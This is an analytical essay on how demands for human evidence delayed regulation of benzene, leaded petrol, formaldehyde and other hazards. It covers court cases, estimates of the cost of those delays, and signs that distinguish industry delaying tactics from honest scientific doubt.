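By the late 1970s, studies of workers had shown that the solvent benzene causes leukaemia, so the evidence did not depend on animal tests. But those workers had generally breathed far more than the 10 ppm that American law then allowed. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm anyway. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

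The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote for four justices that before lowering the limit, OSHA had to find that the existing limit of 10 ppm left workers at significant risk and that a lower one would reduce that risk. Only three of the four joined the passage that placed the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk at 10 ppm was "more likely than not". William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit and wrote separately.

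Stevens wrote that OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or reach anything like scientific certainty before acting, and that it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He did not set a number for significant risk, but he thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly insignificant and that a reasonable person might well want to act on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

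OSHA had one study of deaths at low exposures. Among 594 Dow Chemical workers, three had died of leukaemia where 0.2 deaths were expected, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 9 ppm of benzene. Three or more such deaths would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. But the researchers did not attribute the deaths to benzene, because the men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and because workers exposed to much more benzene had no leukaemia deaths. This second reason extended the high-dose objection from the arguments about mice to evidence from people.

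OSHA might have met Stevens's test using an industry witness's calculation that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk Stevens thought might well justify action. Many of those workers breathed much less than the legal limit of 10 ppm, so the risk to someone at the limit would have been higher. The witness's figure was an upper estimate, but Stevens had said that cautious assumptions were acceptable. OSHA had refused to rely on the calculation, insisting that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely.

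After the 1980 decision, the lack of a risk estimate therefore worked against the worker rather than the employer, as it had under OSHA's policy. OSHA did not adopt the 1 ppm limit until 1987, and researchers have since attributed leukaemia deaths to the delay. In 1981, however, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust and ruled that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits. The danger in that case was plain, since a disabling lung disease affected up to 30% of the workers in some rooms of American cotton mills.

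### Formaldehyde foam: one rat study and the wrong houses

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam, a wall insulation that gives off formaldehyde gas, from homes and schools. The Commission combined the industry's study of nasal cancer in rats with measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, and estimated that living in such a home for nine years would raise a person's cancer risk by up to 51 in a million.

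A federal appeals court struck down the ban the following year. Its chief judge was Charles Clark, not the Tom Clark who had upheld the vinyl chloride limit. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Clark (1983) held that the Commission had not supported its findings with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the judges had applied to leaded petrol. He gave two main reasons.

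The first was that the Commission had not sampled homes at random. Of the 1,164 homes it measured, 827 belonged to people who had complained. In a Canadian survey, formaldehyde averaged 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam, 0.040 in randomly chosen homes with it, and 0.054 in foam-insulated homes that people had enquired about. On those figures, the foam seems to add more than three times as much formaldehyde in the homes people enquired about as in the random ones. The survey did not account for how long ago the foam had been installed, but the Commission never explained why it had not used a random sample.

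Clark's other reason was that the Commission had based a precise estimate on a single experiment with 240 rats. He overstated the problem when he wrote that 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have altered the predicted risk drastically. There were 103 cancers at the top dose, so if risk is proportional to dose, a change of 20 moves the estimate by about a fifth, from 51 in a million to roughly 41 or 61. The shape of the dose-response curve was a much bigger uncertainty, because the rat results did not fit a straight line. Clark noted the controversy over assuming a straight line at low doses but did not rule on it.

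He objected to false precision, and did not hold that animal evidence can never support a ban. He also rejected the industry's claim that human studies had cleared formaldehyde. Those studies covered about 10,000 workers, and a risk of 51 in a million would produce only about half an extra cancer among that many people. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging significant errors of fact and law, but the Fifth Circuit refused in June 1983.

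The petrol case was still very different. In that case the D.C. Circuit said that it did not need "a single dispositive scientific study", because neither science nor government agencies work that way. The EPA had used several kinds of evidence to support a general judgment that the risk was significant. The Commission, by contrast, had offered a specific number, and the judges could attack each of the figures behind it.

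### An electrician's lawsuit

Someone who sues over an illness usually has to show that the defendant's product probably contributed to it, and loses without that proof. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, often put his hands and arms into transformer fluid that turned out to contain PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. He developed lung cancer in 1991 and sued Monsanto, General Electric and Westinghouse. He had smoked for about eight years, and his experts said the PCBs had promoted the cancer.

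The trial judge refused to admit their testimony. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court may overturn such a decision only if the trial judge abused their discretion, and that this judge had not.

The judge's objections to the animal studies look a little like Hockett's list. The mice were infants, they received massive doses by injection, and they developed a different type of lung tumour from Joiner's. The experts knew of no study in which PCBs gave adult mice cancer, and one admitted that no study had shown PCBs causing cancer in any other species. Joiner's side might have been able to answer each objection, but it did not try. It argued instead about whether animal studies could ever support an expert's opinion, and the Court replied that this "was not the issue".

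The Court did not ban animal evidence from lawsuits. It let the judge reject four studies of exposed people as well, so human evidence was not automatically good enough either. Justice John Paul Stevens, who disagreed with part of the decision, stressed that the Court had not said it would have been wrong to admit the testimony, which means another judge could have let a jury hear it.

Stevens's better objection was that the trial judge had tested the studies one at a time. Joiner's experts had weighed them all together, as the EPA does, and had never claimed that any single study was enough. Several weak studies with different flaws can make a fairly strong case, as the mouse experiments and the studies of smokers did for cigarettes. It is harder to say whether Joiner's studies did, because most of them were not in the court record.

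Congress banned nearly all production and sale of PCBs in 1978. It did not need evidence that the chemicals had made any particular person ill, but Joiner had to show in his lawsuit that they had made him ill.

### Europe: no data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and makes producers supply the evidence. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it and provide safety data. On paper, an article headed "No data, no market" bars the company from selling the substance if it doesn't.

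This holds only partly in practice. The data requirements grow with the tonnage a company produces, but even the largest producers do not automatically have to run a two-year cancer study. Companies can also fill gaps with results from similar chemicals. A chemical can be registered without an official checking the data. The law originally required the European Chemicals Agency to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band. The EU raised this to 20% in 2020, after German government scientists found gaps in many files. A company whose file is incomplete can often keep selling while it carries out the missing tests.

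The burden of proof also shifts to the authorities once a substance is on the market. To restrict it, they generally have to show an unacceptable risk, which puts European officials in much the same position as OSHA after the benzene case. But the EU can classify a substance as a presumed human carcinogen on animal evidence alone, and companies then generally may not sell it to the public, either by itself or in mixtures above a set concentration.

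## How long regulation was delayed, and how much of the delay the demand explains

The harm done by waiting for evidence depends on how long the wait lasts, and measuring the wait requires three dates. The first credible warning came when someone with relevant data or expertise first named the harm and gave reasons to expect it. The first binding restriction is the first lasting rule, made because of that harm, that sellers or employers had to obey. Effective protection begins when the product is gone or exposure has fallen to the level regulators eventually settled on.

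The start date is the most open to choice. Infante's *Benzene* begins its history of the solvent in 1897, with a report of bone marrow failure among young women making bicycle tyres in Sweden. Two doctors published the first case of leukaemia attributed to benzene in 1928. In 1977 Infante, an epidemiologist who later worked on standards at OSHA, published the first study of a group of workers exposed specifically to benzene, and found 5 to 10 times the usual risk of leukaemia. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) required American employers to meet a limit of 1 ppm from 10 December 1987. The delay was therefore 90, 59 or 10 years, depending on which warning one counts from.

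The date when a delay ended is also a matter of judgement. Kovarik puts the end of leaded petrol in the United States at 1986, ten years before the legal ban. OSHA set its benzene limit at 1 ppm because it thought employers could not feasibly go lower, though it estimated that exposure at that level over a 45-year career would still cause 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

The first binding restriction on cigarettes was the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required every American packet from 1 January 1966 to carry a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law stopped anyone from requiring a different health statement on the packet. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported that Algeria had become the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, 99 years after the first warning about it. Some small aircraft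 still burn leaded fuel.

The dates below are for the United States unless marked otherwise. They leave out restrictions that did not last, such as the local bans on leaded petrol in 1924 and the 1982 ban on formaldehyde foam.

| Product | First credible warning | First binding restriction | Effective protection | Years from warning to protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950, studies of patients (Doll and Hill) | 1966, warning label (Cigarette Labeling Act) | None yet for smokers | 16 to the label |
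| Leaded petrol | 1922, letter to the Public Health Service (Needleman and Gee) | 1973, limits on lead content (D.C. Circuit) | 1996, ban (Clean Air Act); 2021 worldwide (DW) | 74; 99 worldwide |
| Vinyl chloride | 1961, liver damage in animals (Dow's published study); 1970, cancer in rats (Viola's report) | 1974, limit of 50 ppm (OSHA's emergency rule) | 1975, limit of 1 ppm upheld (Judge Tom Clark's ruling) | 14 or 5 |
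| Benzene | 1897, bone marrow failure; 1928, leukaemia (Infante) | 1971, limit of 10 ppm (Stevens's opinion) | 1987, limit of 1 ppm (OSHA) | 90 or 59 |
| Formaldehyde | 1979, cancer in rats (the industry institute's notice to agencies) | 1987, limit of 1 ppm (OSHA's rule of that year) | 1992, limit of 0.75 ppm (OSHA's amended rule) | 13 |

### What else took the time

It is tempting to read the last column as the price of demanding proof in people. Most of it has other explanations.

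One reason for the delay was that no federal agency had the power to act. None could limit lead in petrol until the Clean Air Act of 1970, and by then 48 of the 51 years between the first warning and the first federal limit had passed. Congress passed the law creating OSHA in the same year, nine years into the thirteen between Dow's warning about vinyl chloride and the emergency limit. Congress could have created these powers sooner, but companies that kept insisting there was no hazard gave it less reason to.

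Money also mattered. According to Kovarik, Thomas Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. By the 1950s the profits were in the billions. Shoemakers in Turkey switched to benzene-based glue in 1961 because it was practical and cheaper than their old glue, not because they were waiting for a study, and an epidemic of leukaemia followed.

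Benzene is a poor example of delay caused by a demand for human evidence, because the human evidence came before the animal evidence. In 1939 doctors reported poisonings at exposures of about 25 and even 10 ppm. In 1946 an American association of workplace hygienists recommended a limit of 100 ppm. Infante thinks such bodies usually recommended whatever employers could easily achieve. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, wrote in 1948 that the only absolutely safe level was zero, but recommended "50 ppm or less". At OSHA's hearings in 1977 an industry witness demanded animal evidence instead, arguing that benzene could not cause leukaemia in workers because it had not caused cancer in animals. According to Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 1982 IARC still rated the animal evidence as limited.

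Honest uncertainty explains some of the sixteen years before cigarettes carried a warning label. A careful official in 1950 had only case-control studies and could reasonably have waited for the cohort studies. After that, addiction probably mattered more than any argument about evidence. A ban would have taken cigarettes away from tens of millions of people who found it very hard to stop smoking. Drivers, by contrast, were not addicted to leaded fuel, and most would not have noticed the lack of lead in a car built to run without it.

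Lobbying also contributed to the delay, as did the general slowness of agencies that have been sued a lot. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) counted seven OSHA health standards in two decades, one of which Congress revoked, compared with six in 1978 alone. Forgetting contributed too. According to Kovarik, when the companies and the EPA went to court over leaded petrol in the 1970s, none of the lawyers knew about the public fight of the 1920s.

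Of the delays in these disputes, the one over vinyl chloride is most plausibly explained by the demand for human proof. Viola reported cancer in rats in May 1970, but OSHA did not cut the exposure limit until ten weeks after it learned of the dead workers in Louisville. The demand can therefore explain a delay of at most nearly four years. Secrecy accounts for some of that time, because the companies did not disclose the later result at 250 ppm.

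### Working out what a delay cost

To say how many people a demand for proof harmed, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. In the simplest form:

harm due to the demand = avoidable harm per year × years of delay × share of the delay due to the demand

Avoidable harm is the harm under the old rule minus the harm under the new one. It is usually much less than the total harm the product did. For a slow disease, it means the deaths that one year's exposure will eventually cause.

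Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, examined the delay in regulating benzene from 1978, when OSHA issued a permanent rule cutting the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, to 1987, when it issued one that lasted. A court had already blocked an emergency version in 1977. They estimated that about 9,600 American workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 to more than 10 ppm. Using three studies of workers, they estimated that 45 years at 10 ppm would cause 44 to 152 extra leukaemia deaths, apparently per 1,000 people. They assumed that lower or shorter exposures would cause proportionately fewer deaths.

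They estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during those nine years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia, or roughly 3 to 54 for each year of delay. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom. The three studies differ only by a factor of about 3.5, so the remaining factor of nearly five probably comes from uncertainty about how much benzene the workers were breathing. Infante co-wrote a separate estimate of 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

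Neither estimate gives the third number, the share of the delay due to the demand. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier* (2023) says the American Petroleum Institute tied the rule up in court for nearly a decade. But the Supreme Court threw out the limit in July 1980, and OSHA then took seven more years to issue a new one. If OSHA could have produced an acceptable rule by 1983 by hurrying, the demand for better proof would account for five of the nine years. The table shows how this change and two others, each made separately, affect the estimate.

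| Assumption | Leukaemia deaths due to the demand |
|---|---|
| The demand caused the whole delay, and risk is proportional to dose | 30 to 490 |
| The demand caused only five of the nine years | 17 to 272 |
| Workers in the underlying studies had breathed twice as much benzene as the estimate assumed | 15 to 245 |
| Benzene causes no leukaemia at 10 ppm or below | Close to 0 |

The third row matters because past exposures are uncertain. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk* (1989), in the same volume of the same journal, argued that old blood tests from a key plant fitted much higher exposures than the published estimates. If workers had breathed twice as much, the estimated risk per ppm would be halved.

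The same paper suggested that benzene might have a threshold, and the last row is based on a threshold of 10 ppm. In that case, only the 370 most exposed workers would have been in danger. If their exposure figures were averages over a shift, their employers were already breaking the old limit, and a stricter one might not have saved them. The Petroleum Institute essentially argued for this threshold, saying there was no extra risk below 10 ppm. That now looks wrong, because a study of Chinese workers in the 1990s found more blood cancers in a group that had breathed a steady average of only 1.2 ppm for five and a half years. Consultants to the chemical industry have disputed the exposure figures in that study as well.

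Another problem with the share, which better data would not fix, is that two causes can each account for the whole delay. The 1978 limit was struck down because the Petroleum Institute sued, and also because OSHA refused to rely on an available estimate of the risk. If the limit would have survived without the lawsuit, and would also have survived without OSHA's refusal, then each caused the whole delay and their shares add up to 200%. The demand and OSHA's refusal could therefore each have caused up to 490 deaths, but the two figures can't be added because they count the same deaths.

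The delay produced better evidence, including a clearly positive animal experiment in 1986. OSHA had chosen a limit of 1 ppm in 1978, and it set the same limit after nine more years of research and argument.

### What lead cost in IQ

Far more people breathed lead from petrol than worked with benzene. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 points each.

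They started with blood samples from 11,616 young children, which government surveys collected between 1976 and 2016. No accurate national figures exist for earlier years, so they used the relationship between children's blood lead and petrol sales from 1976 to 1993 to estimate blood lead back to 1940. They then converted blood lead to lost IQ points, using pooled studies of children from several countries, and multiplied by the number of people born in each year.

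People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points each, and those born in the next five years lost nearly as much. Together these two groups number about 41 million and lost nearly 240 million points, so each further year of births at those lead levels added around 24 million points to the loss. That is close to the yearly figure needed for the formula, but somewhat too high, because the estimate covers lead from all sources and petrol probably accounted for no more than about three quarters of blood lead in the mid-1970s.

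The projection back to 1940 is the weakest step. It assumes that petrol and blood lead were related in the same way before 1976 as afterwards, and McFarland and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss heavy exposure from paint and old pipes. Any remaining confounding in the studies of children would also bias the conversion to IQ. An error of a quarter in either direction would not be surprising, but only a much larger one would make the loss small.

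Lead exposure did more harm than lowering IQ. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes later work in which McFarland and Reuben also estimated changes in personality across the population. The United Nations credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded gasoline with preventing 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

If Kehoe's rule that critics must show an actual hazard delayed federal limits by even five years around 1970, it would account for about 90 million lost IQ points under the formula (24 million × 5 × three quarters). The five years are a guess, and the calculation also assumes that an earlier limit would have removed the lead at once, whereas the phase-out took more than two decades.

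### The trouble with famous cases

All five products in the table turned out to be harmful, and that is largely why their histories were written. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings and 20 are right. Historians will write about the worst delays among the 20, and readers will conclude, perhaps correctly, that officials should have listened. But the histories won't show what would have been lost by acting on the other 80. Hansen and Tickner's review covered false alarms, but it could not establish what proportion of warnings are right either.

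Hindsight also affects which warnings people quote. Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government realised the danger. The forecast was a good one. But the year before, he had told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause "mania to persons along the avenue". Kovarik records no such incident among the public. An official who heard both warnings at the time could not easily have known which to take seriously.

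A fairer test is to compare governments that had similar evidence but acted at different times, since none of them knew how things would turn out. Lead paint allows this comparison. In 1892 an Australian doctor connected lead poisoning in ten children with the paint on verandas and window frames. In 1914 American doctors reported the death of a child who had chewed the paint on a crib. Many European countries and Australia banned lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, according to Needleman and Gee. A 1921 International Labour Organization convention required countries that ratified it to keep white lead out of most indoor painting. The United States did not ban lead paint indoors until 1971, some forty or fifty years later, and the paint was still widespread in its poorer neighbourhoods decades after that.

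The evidence available in the 1920s was therefore good enough for a reasonable government to act on. But the comparison does not show that a demand for human proof delayed American regulation, because evidence from painters and children was already available on both sides of the Atlantic. The European and Australian rules were meant to protect painters, and children benefited more or less by accident. A government that had waited for good studies of children might have taken as long as the United States did.

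Europeans were slower than Americans to phase out leaded petrol, so they were not simply more cautious. American cars began to need unleaded fuel in the mid-1970s, while the treaty that started Europe's general phase-out dates from 1998.

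## Telling a delaying tactic from an honest doubt

A demand for more evidence can delay a rule for years even when nobody wants the delay, and a company that wants delay can raise a valid objection. Anyone judging an objection therefore has to ask separately whether it is valid, whether the person making it is sincere, and whether it delays action.

Saccharin's sellers had a product to protect, but they were probably right that the rat tumours had no bearing on people. R. A. Fisher, by contrast, seems to have been sincere but wrong about smoking. The historian Robert Proctor, who wants cigarettes abolished, suspects Fisher was naive rather than deceptive, according to *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

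The sincerity of an objection also doesn't determine whether it causes delay. The scientists who blamed a stabiliser for the tumours in mice given trichloroethylene raised a fair point, and it took fourteen years to settle. The tobacco industry tried and failed to write a minimum relative risk of 2 into European rules. British American Tobacco's managers had wanted such rules to prevent smoking restrictions.

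Other people can also use an objection to cause delay, whatever the person who raised it intended. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes a 2003 paper that claimed to invalidate a famous graph of past temperatures but relied on an incorrect version of the data. A US senator used the paper that year to oppose a bill on greenhouse gas emissions.

### What a motive can show

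A bad motive does not refute an argument or necessarily make research unsound. In the 1960s the sugar industry sponsored research that blamed fat for heart disease, which drew attention away from sugar. *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (de Melo-Martín, 2023) notes that the findings about fat were arguably sound. Similarly, the tobacco industry liked being able to point to another cause of lung cancer, and it supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly and correctly linked the disease to asbestos.

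The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the main international report on climate change. Biddle and Leuschner think something was wrong with the offer, but they don't blame the pursuit of a particular result or the desire for money. Scientists often try to obtain a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can help science by spreading researchers across more approaches. The problem arises when a scientist cares only about the money, because then nothing keeps their choice of methods honest. But it is very hard to show that any particular scientist cares only about the money.

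Motive matters more when the listener has to take something on trust. Anyone could check Fisher's reasoning about genes, but in 1981 DuPont's employees could not check what the company knew about birth defects. Suppose an honest laboratory would report "no harm found" for 90% of safe substances and 30% of harmful ones. Its reassurance is three times as likely when the substance is safe as when it is harmful. If a company also reports "no harm" for half of the results that do show harm, the ratio drops to about 1.5. If it would report "no harm" whatever it found, the ratio is 1, and the listener should ignore the reassurance but shouldn't treat it as evidence of harm.

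Evidence about motives also often comes late. De Melo-Martín points out that the documents exposing the tobacco industry's intentions became public many years after the research, when the damage was done. Financial conflicts of interest are visible sooner, but many people who have them do sound work.

Carrier (2018), in *Identifying agnotological ploys*, suggests setting intentions aside and comparing what a study's design can show with the conclusion its publishers draw. If a cancer can take more than 15 years to appear, a company that follows its workers for only 15 years and announces that a solvent does not cause it would fail this test, even if everyone there believed the claim. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* similarly argues that dissent can damage science without any outside agenda, and that skewed research and its effective spread to the public matter most.

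### Six signs

People still have to decide whom to trust before the archives open. The following signs suggest a delaying tactic, though each can mislead.

1. The objector believes one thing in private and says another in public.
2. Nobody can obtain the evidence demanded unless the product harms people first.
3. The objector does not say in advance what would settle the matter, or asks for something else once somebody supplies it.
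4. The objector examines alarming studies much harder than reassuring ones.
5. The objector blocks or withholds the very evidence they ask for.
6. The objector refuses even interim precautions while researchers gather the evidence.

A gap between private belief and public statement is the most direct evidence of insincerity. Philip Morris promoted the rule that would have set aside most human studies of second-hand smoke. Its chief scientist received a letter from Ragnar Rylander, a paid consultant, about rats exposed to sidestream smoke, which comes off a cigarette's burning end. According to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, mainstream smoke, which smokers inhale, would have needed three times the concentration of particles to produce similar reactions. Nose damage in rats doesn't prove that the smoke causes lung cancer in people, but the company had less excuse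 for doubt than outsiders did. Such a gap can still mislead, because a company's spokesperson may honestly disagree with its researchers or never have seen their results.

Demanding evidence that can only come after the harm has no downside for someone who wants delay, but an honest doubter may mention the same missing evidence to describe accurately what scientists cannot do. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, imagined forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and making another thousand smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. He called such an experiment "totally impossible" and said this was not the researchers' fault. Pointing to impossible evidence is a stronger sign of a delaying tactic when the person also says that governments must not act without it.

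Someone who objects only to cause delay has reason not to say in advance what evidence would be enough, because somebody might produce it. Legg and colleagues quote two critics, Egilman and Billings, who complain that companies ask for animal proof when only the human evidence is positive, and for human proof when only the animal evidence is. But honest scientists also change their requirements, because new experiments have new flaws. For example, nobody could have complained about the surgery on Auerbach's beagles before he operated on them. Wanting more research is not suspicious in itself either. Parascandola and colleagues report that the reviewers of the smoking evidence in 1959 accepted that further study was worthwhile, and objected only to postponing all judgment until it was finished.

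A complaint about a study's method should apply whatever the study finds, so people who raise it only against unwelcome findings are probably objecting to the findings. But unequal scrutiny can be reasonable, because surprising results deserve more of it and wrongly clearing a carcinogen may do more harm than wrongly suspecting a harmless substance. People who object selectively should be able to give a reason of this kind.

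Someone who sincerely wanted evidence would have little reason to suppress it. When Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats gave unwelcome results, the company told the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish, according to Legg and colleagues. Less dramatic cases are harder to judge, because companies also close laboratories to save money and keep genuine trade secrets, and independent scientists leave many negative results unpublished.

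Someone who is unsure whether a product is dangerous has a reason to accept cheap precautions while the evidence is gathered, so refusing them can be a sign that they are stalling. But the refusal may be sincere. De Melo-Martín argues that people often oppose a policy because of their values, such as a concern about fairness or economic cost, even when they accept the science. Accepting a precaution is also weak evidence of honest doubt. For example, Ethyl stopped selling leaded petrol for about a year, then sold it for decades.

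### Trying the signs on hard cases

The Gallaher memo on the smoking beagles seems to contradict public dismissals of the experiment, but those came from people at the American Tobacco Institute, and Gallaher was a British company. Showing that Gallaher lied would require a contrary public statement from Gallaher itself. Frontline's *Auerbach Dog Study* reproduces the memo as proof of what cigarette companies knew by 1970. The research manager took some of the memo's views from a memorandum dated 25 February, so Gallaher's researchers had formed part of their opinion within three weeks of the announcement.

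The memo is also a good example of honest doubt. The manager checked each objection to the experiment against the evidence before deciding how much it mattered. By contrast, the Tobacco Institute's complaint about stressful laboratory conditions was so broad that no experiment on laboratory dogs could have answered it.

Peacock, a Glasgow researcher who was also sceptical about the human evidence in 1955, did much better. Peacock suggested that people might differ greatly in susceptibility and that town air might play a part, but also set out what a realistic smoking test would need and started one on chickens. An earlier experiment had shown that a chemical could give birds cancer of the bronchi, so there was some reason to think the test could produce a positive result.

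Fisher is harder to classify. He named two studies he wanted, one on whether inhaling smoke made lung cancer more common and another on whether smokers differed genetically from non-smokers, and then sought data on both. He obtained Doll and Hill's original counts, in which 62% of the male smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 68% of those without it. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, Fisher (1959) argued that if inhaled smoke caused the cancer, inhalers should have been more common among the cancer patients, and that even equal percentages would have refuted the idea. This was a real puzzle that Doll and Hill needed to address.

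Fisher was much less careful with explanations he liked. When early figures seemed to link pipes and cigars with lung cancer, he thought researchers might have put some patients in the wrong smoking category. When Doll and Hill suggested that patients had misunderstood the question about inhaling, he treated it as an evasion. His first evidence that genes influence smoking came from 82 pairs of German twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of the 51 identical pairs and 16 of the 31 fraternal pairs. These figures don't show whether the same genes cause lung cancer. *When Genius Errs* (Stolley, 1991) concluded that Fisher had been unwilling to examine all the available data.

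His condition for accepting the case against cigarettes was also badly chosen. He wrote in 1958 that one could confidently infer causation only if smokers and non-smokers turned out to be genetically alike. But a gene that only made people enjoy tobacco would make smokers differ genetically from non-smokers, even if cigarettes caused all of the smokers' extra cancers.

Fisher called giving up smoking as a precaution "an entirely rational attitude", but he objected to publicly funded campaigns that would frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers without certain knowledge of a danger. One can disagree with this objection and still believe it was sincere. Stolley thought Fisher had ideological objections to mass health campaigns, but also noted that he smoked and had consulted for the tobacco industry.

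Two of the signs can't be used to judge Yandell Henderson, who attacked a reassuring experiment on leaded petrol. He wanted restrictions, so he had no reason to resist precautions or to demand evidence that required more exposure. A better question for critics of a product is what result would persuade them that it was safe. Henderson sometimes held his own side to a lower standard. His newspaper warning about mania on Fifth Avenue was much looser than his complaint about the diluted exhaust, and he would surely have attacked the Bureau of Mines for an equally loose reassurance.

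In 1977 the saccharin makers would have looked much like the tobacco companies, because they had money at stake and nobody could yet explain why the rats' tumours should not matter to people. Evidence about rat urine and studies of people who had kept using sweeteners later distinguished the two cases.

Peacock, and to a large extent Fisher, differed from the Tobacco Institute in stating in advance what evidence would persuade them and in helping to produce it. Unequal scrutiny and resistance to precautions do not distinguish honest doubt from delay, because Fisher showed the first and, to some extent, the second, and both can come from stubbornness as easily as from bad faith. Private documents can be decisive, but only if they belong to the person who made the public statement. None of these signs could have shown in 1977 that the objection to the saccharin tests was right, or in 1958 that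 Fisher was wrong.

### Misleading people with true results

The signs concern what one objector says and does. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to show how an industry could mislead policymakers without saying anything false.

In the model, scientists compare two options. Option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether its rate is 55% or 45%. For cigarettes, option B might be quitting. In each round, the scientists who favour B test it a fixed number of times and share their results with colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers start out doubtful about B, run no tests, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result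 but shows policymakers only those in which B did badly.

In many versions of the model, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though nobody had faked or hidden a result.

Suppose, for example, that 20 scientists each test B ten times per round. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. An average study has one more success than failures, so hearing from ten scientists multiplies the odds by about 7.4. But 26% of the studies have more failures than successes by chance, which gives the propagandist about five to share in each round. Those five studies together multiply the odds by about 0.04. A policymaker who began 25% confident in B would typically be about 9% confident after hearing both the scientists and the propagandist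 for one round.

Larger studies make this much harder, because fewer of them give a wrong result by chance. The table uses the same success rate and assumes all the scientists are testing B.

| Tests of B in each study | Studies that favour A by luck | Share of scientists a policymaker must hear from for the truth to win on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Even hearing from all of them is not enough |
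| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% | Almost none |

These figures come from the main version of the model, in which a policymaker counts a study twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without double counting, in which the propagandist was weaker but the overall pattern was similar.

Adding more scientists can make matters worse if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the propagandist has more results to choose from that mislead by chance. A propagandist can also run new studies and publish only the convenient ones, which works best when each study is tiny. With enough money for 1,000 tests, running each as a separate study would yield about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish. Sharing other people's results is often cheaper and more effective, and it is harder to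 detect.

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. American broadcasters worked under an official rule of this kind, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987.

The model weakens the case for judging evidence by the sincerity of the person presenting it. Checking that each statement is true will not expose the propagandist, and the journalist distorts the evidence without meaning to. Tobacco companies also set out to amplify sceptics, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes, and a sincere sceptic may be more useful to them than an insincere one. An official would often do better to ask for all the studies than to ask whether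 the person presenting a few of them is honest.

The policymakers in the model are unusually trusting, though, because they never suspect that someone has selected the evidence. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model alone cannot show that this is what happened with tobacco. The model also covers only errors due to chance, so collecting every mouse study will not resolve a dispute about whether mouse skin resembles a human lung.

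### Corporate influence beyond selective sharing

Selective sharing is one of many tactics. Legg and colleagues drew on 68 publications to identify eight industries that try to influence science: alcohol, chemicals, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, medicine, and tobacco. They sorted the industries' methods into five broad strategies, which they divided into 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics.

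| Broad strategy | An example Legg and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Influence which research scientists carry out and publish | One trial of an antipsychotic drug appeared in six journals under different authors' names |
| Influence how people interpret research | Consultants reanalysed data on the metal beryllium until its link with lung cancer was no longer statistically significant |
| Spread favourable messages | Coca-Cola set up an institute to give health professionals its version of nutrition |
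| Change how governments use science | Philip Morris was the driving force behind an American law that lets companies challenge the evidence agencies use |
| Build trust in the industry | ExxonMobil advertised its links with Stanford University after funding research there |

The tobacco industry is known to have used all 19 of the narrower strategies and the gambling industry ten, but this doesn't mean that gambling companies behave better. Lawsuits have forced tobacco companies to release far more documents, and Legg and colleagues warn against taking missing evidence as a sign that an industry does not use a strategy.

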